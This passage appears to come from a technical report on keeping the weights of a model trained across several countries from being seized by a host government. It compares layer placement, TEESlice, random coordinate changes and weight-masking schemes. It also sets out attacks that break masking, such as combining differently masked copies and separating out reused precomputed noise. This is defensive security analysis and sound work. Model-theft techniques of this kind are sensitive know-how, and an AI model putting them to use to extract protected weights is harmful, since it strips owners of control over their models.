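If the state seizes the fragment openly during training, the partners know about it before they release the model. They could postpone the release, or at first use the model only themselves. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a delay of that length would keep the state from querying the model while the fragment is most likely to be worth using. The partners would lose four months of income and would have to prevent their own users from passing the model's answers to the state.

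Retiring a model after its release stops new queries, but the state keeps the answers it has already collected. Training a replacement from scratch would require a second full training run. Training the old weights further is cheaper, but the state might still be able to use its fragment with the new version. Retirement is therefore most practical when the partners already have a separately trained successor.

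### Which layers to keep away from exposed sites

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, attackers failed to repair a model that lacked only its first two layers. A host state in the example already lacks 60 layers, so withholding two more adds little to the training it must do. Withholding the token table and the first layers still helps, because the remaining block cannot process text. The state would have a middle block instead of a bottom one and would need substitutes on both sides of it.

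The partners could therefore keep both ends of the model at a small separate site. That site would hold the token table, the first two layers, the last two layers and the output matrix, about 3.7 billion weights in all. Each of the four large sites would hold 19 of the remaining 76 layers, so a government that seized any one of them would get a block of middle layers.

This arrangement makes the model slower. Each token would cross five boundaries between sites instead of three, although in the original layout the fourth site also has to send each chosen token back to the first. With a delay of 100 milliseconds per crossing, the wait per generated token would therefore rise from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds.

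The small site would become a sensitive target. A government that seized it would have few weights, but could calculate the hidden states that enter the missing middle layers. If it could also see full logits, it might be able to estimate the hidden states that leave those layers. The partners could place the two ends of the model in different countries, which would add another tenth of a second per token.

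Withholding the largest singular components, as in SLIP, is difficult across borders. The exposed site can't continue a computation until it receives the missing part of each protected matrix's result. If a server abroad supplied these parts, protecting one matrix in each of 80 layers would add about 16 seconds of waiting per token, and protecting only five layers would still add a second. To avoid this delay, the server would have to be inside the exposed site, within the host state's physical reach. Refael and colleagues designed SLIP for running a finished model. During training, the weights change at every step, so the partners would have to keep recalculating which components to withhold.

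### TEESlice: dividing the model before the private training

With all these placements, the exposed site still holds weights shaped by the consortium's private training. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dividing the model before that training begins. It leaves a public model's weights unchanged and adds small private networks called slices, each of which takes the output of one layer and feeds a later one. Only the slices learn from the private data, and they run in secure hardware, so anyone who copies the exposed part gets only weights they could have downloaded. The method starts with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest for as long as the accuracy stays acceptable.

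Li and colleagues tested the design on five kinds of image classifier and four sets of photographs. The attackers' copies were on average 1.32 times as accurate as copies made with queries alone, compared with 3.85 times for the best earlier scheme. An average of 3.44 per cent of the computing had to run in secure hardware, whereas the earlier schemes would have needed averages of 46 to 97 per cent to match the protection of shielding the whole model. The classifiers lost about 0.3 per cent of their accuracy, except for one old network, which improved because its replacement used a stronger public model.

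The results behind the ratio of 1.32 are uneven. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 31.4 per cent accuracy, against 19.9 per cent with queries alone. Attackers who ignored the slices and used only the structure of the public model reached 25.6 per cent. Knowing how the slices were arranged may have helped a little, or the differences may be due to chance. In another test, using 50 to 30,000 queries, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from complete shielding, though this does not prove the two are equal.

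For language models, the slices are LoRA layers, which are pairs of narrow matrices added alongside the large ones. In the example model, a pair with an inner width of 16 would add about 262,000 weights to a matrix with 67 million. Li and colleagues report that shielding only these layers protects a large language model as well as shielding all of it.

The design suits a consortium only if the partners are willing to lose the exposed part. If they build on an open model, seizing the exposed layers gives the host state nothing new, but all their private training has to fit into the slices. That may be possible for reinforcement learning, which barely changes the weights, but it would be harder for mid-training. A consortium that trains from scratch has no public part, but it could expose its own pretrained model and keep only the later training in slices. A seizure would then give the host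 state a quarter of the pretrained model but none of the later training. No published work has tested this variant.

Data passes between the slices and the exposed layers at many points, so the slices would also have to be at the exposed site to avoid long delays. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not physically attack the secure hardware, for example by manipulating its voltage, but a government that controls the building could try to do so.

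### Random changes of coordinates

The scheme of Long and colleagues, called Unextractable Protocol Models, makes blocks copied at different times incompatible. Let V be the last matrix of one block and U the first matrix of the block above it. The lower site generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the upper site. Each site then changes its own weights:

V → V·T and U → T⁻¹·U

A hidden state that used to leave the lower block as x now leaves it as x·T. The upper block cancels the change, because

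(x·T)·(T⁻¹·U) = x·U

Both sites then delete T, and the model's answers stay the same.

For example, suppose x is (2, −1) and U is a single column (3, 1), so their product is 5. If T rotates the coordinates by 90 degrees, x becomes (1, 2) and U becomes (−1, 3), and the product is still 5. Someone who combines the old lower block with the new upper block multiplies (2, −1) by (−1, 3) and gets −5.

The scheme also adds a matrix to the residual connections to convert the coordinates at a block's input into those at its output. Each block therefore depends on the coordinate changes at both its boundaries.

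Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two models, one with 0.5 billion weights and one with 1 billion. At 32-bit precision, perplexity rose by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors eventually ruined the models, unless the software applied each change to a high-precision copy and then rounded the result for use. With a change every 30 seconds, serving the larger model took about 3 per cent longer, used 0.1 per cent more bandwidth and needed 10 per cent more GPU memory. These figures come from a simulation on a single machine. In the example model, T would take up 537 megabytes at 64-bit precision, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries in under half a second.

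Training slowed by only 1.6 per cent, but the partners could not use Adam, a very common training algorithm. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs that a site needs to convert the average to new coordinates. Long and colleagues instead used Muon, which keeps no such average.

In a test of how useful mismatched blocks are, attackers received every layer of the 1-billion-weight model, each copied at a different time. The assembled model was at first no better than one with random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train a model to that level from scratch. For a stricter target of 17, it took at least 80 per cent.

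Long and colleagues think that even 10 per cent of a large model's training compute would be too much for most individual attackers. A government could pay more. Sixty per cent of the original compute costs about $5 million for the example model, and perhaps $500 million for a frontier model.

The percentage might also be lower for a model divided among four countries. The test treated every layer as a separate block, whereas a model split across four sites has only three boundaries. An attacker with all four blocks might keep them fixed and train only a converter at each boundary, but no published test measures how much training that would take.

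### Why repeated seizures are the better case for this defence

The scheme's design suggests that it protects better against repeated seizures than against a single one, though this is an inference, not a measured result. All the layers in one fragment come from the same moment, so they fit together. Later changes of coordinates do not make them less useful, because the deployed model's answers stay the same. A state with the bottom 20 layers can therefore train a substitute for the other 60 in the coordinates of its own fragment. Long and colleagues mention an attacker who keeps a large part of the model fixed and trains the rest, but random matrices at the boundaries do not prevent this.

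The scheme helps when the host state, or an ally, later gets a second block. A single change soon after the first seizure would make the stolen block incompatible with anything copied afterwards, provided the host state does not learn T.

Query access could undo this protection. An attacker who has the hidden states for the same text before and after a change can solve linear equations to find the matrix that connects them. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same input is very unlikely to appear at both times, but they do not consider an attacker who can choose the text by sending queries. A state that holds the old bottom layers could calculate the hidden states in the old coordinates, and an accomplice at the next site could record them in the new coordinates. In the example model, about 8,200 tokens would be enough if the bottom layers had not changed in any other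 way. Further training would make the result approximate.

The scheme also assumes a large group of small participants, whom the software assigns to blocks at random. Suppose an attacker controls a share p of the machines, each of S blocks has R copies, and the attacker takes part for n steps. The probability of collecting a compatible set is then roughly

(p·R·n)^S without the changes, and (n − 2)·(3·p·R)^S with them

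as long as these values are small. With 1 per cent of the machines, three copies of each of ten blocks and a million steps, the attacker would almost certainly succeed without the changes. With them, the chance is about 1 in 29,000.

These formulas do not apply to a national host, which may run a quarter of the machines and keep the same block for years. It also takes part in every change at its own boundaries and could save the matrices it is supposed to delete. A consortium of such hosts can get much of the same protection from the simpler rule that a site never moves from one block to another.

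Changing coordinates would also make it harder for the partners to recover from a seizure. A backup of the missing block made before the last change would no longer fit the neighbouring blocks. The partners would have to update the backup after every change, and whichever site kept it would hold a larger fragment of the weights. Long and colleagues also warn that safety testers cannot inspect the full weights if nobody has them.

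### Masks that leak

Masking disguises the weights so that an ordinary processor can compute with them, while a secure enclave removes the disguise from the results. Two papers from 2026 show that several such schemes leak more than their designers claimed.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, compared seven published schemes. They found that all seven disguise a matrix W with some combination of the same four operations:

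W′ = (W + S + L)·D·Π

S changes a few entries, L adds a low-rank matrix, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. Designers choose these operations because the enclave can reverse them with little computation. Completely random changes to every entry would hide the weights far better, but removing their effect would take the enclave as much work as the original calculation.

The operations leave too much of each column intact. For example, if the owner doubles the column (3, 4) and moves it, the result is (6, 8), which still points in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues' attack compares several differently masked versions of the same weights and removes most of what the masks added. It then matches the result against the public model the owner started from, and trains it on a small number of answers.

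They tested the attack on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, which classified sentences or images.

| What the attackers had, besides the public model and a few answers | Copy's average accuracy (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5 |
| Weights masked by ArrowCloak, which combines three of the operations | 90.3 |
| Weights masked by all four operations together | 90.0 |
| Weights without a mask | 91.1 |

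Across the masking schemes tested, the copies were about 1.45 times as accurate as those made without any of the owner's weights. With the weights completely exposed, the ratio was 1.46, so masking provided almost no protection. Each accuracy figure comes from one run, and the models only had to choose among fixed answers, which is much easier to copy than writing text.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger mask that mixes several columns and rows. Under the same attack, the average ratio fell to 1.00. They did not adapt the attack to the new mask, and they do not claim that the mask is secure in general.

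The attack's last stage needs the public model that training started from. A consortium that trained from scratch would therefore be harder to attack this way, but the earlier stages use only the masked versions and would still remove part of the masking.

The second weakness concerns the data rather than the weights. In many schemes, the enclave adds random noise m to the data a before sending it to the exposed processor. It later subtracts the noise's effect:

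(a + m)·W − m·W = a·W

Calculating m·W for fresh noise takes as much work as calculating a·W, so the enclave would save nothing by using the faster processor. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the usual shortcut. The enclave stores a small set of noise vectors and their products with W, and mixes them in new proportions each time. All the noise lies in the few directions those vectors span, so an observer who collects enough messages can identify these directions and separate the noise from the data.

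In one scheme, reusing noise calculated in advance revealed the secret reordering that protected the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes, and report that the method also works on models with 405 billion weights. Unlike the attack by Zhou and colleagues, it needs no public starting model. SLIP also calculates the effect of its noise in advance, so a consortium using it would have to never reuse the noise.

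Saini and colleagues found the same flaw in the hidden tests that some schemes mix with real data to check that the exposed processor computes correctly. If the enclave builds the tests from a small stored set, the processor can detect them, return correct results for them and falsify everything else. A consortium that relied on such tests could miss a site's tampering with the model.

### If the seized site still serves the model

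These weaknesses are most serious when a host state has secretly copied its block and continues to serve the model. The state then gets another masked version of the same weights each time the enclave changes the mask, so refreshing the mask, which is meant to prevent attacks, supplies the several versions that Zhou and colleagues' attack requires. The state also collects a constant stream of messages with reused noise and can query the deployed model for the answers it needs. After an open seizure, the state has only what the site recorded before the partners stopped using the site.

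The partners should therefore assume that the host of a serving site can eventually read its masked weights. If they suspect a seizure, they should not leave the site in service just because its weights are masked. But if they remove the site and the three remaining sites share its work, each will hold about 27 of the 80 layers, so a second seizure would yield a third of the model instead of a quarter. A change of coordinates would be most useful in this case, since it would keep the fragments from the two seizures from fitting together directly.

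A national data centre might not need masks, because recent data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation, have a protected mode that can shield the computation itself. Li and colleagues consider such processors too expensive for ordinary users, but a consortium training a large model would probably buy them anyway. The fragment's secrecy would then depend on whether the hardware can withstand a government that has physical control of it. The studies of TEESlice and the two masking weaknesses do not test this, because they all assume that the secure hardware cannot be breached.
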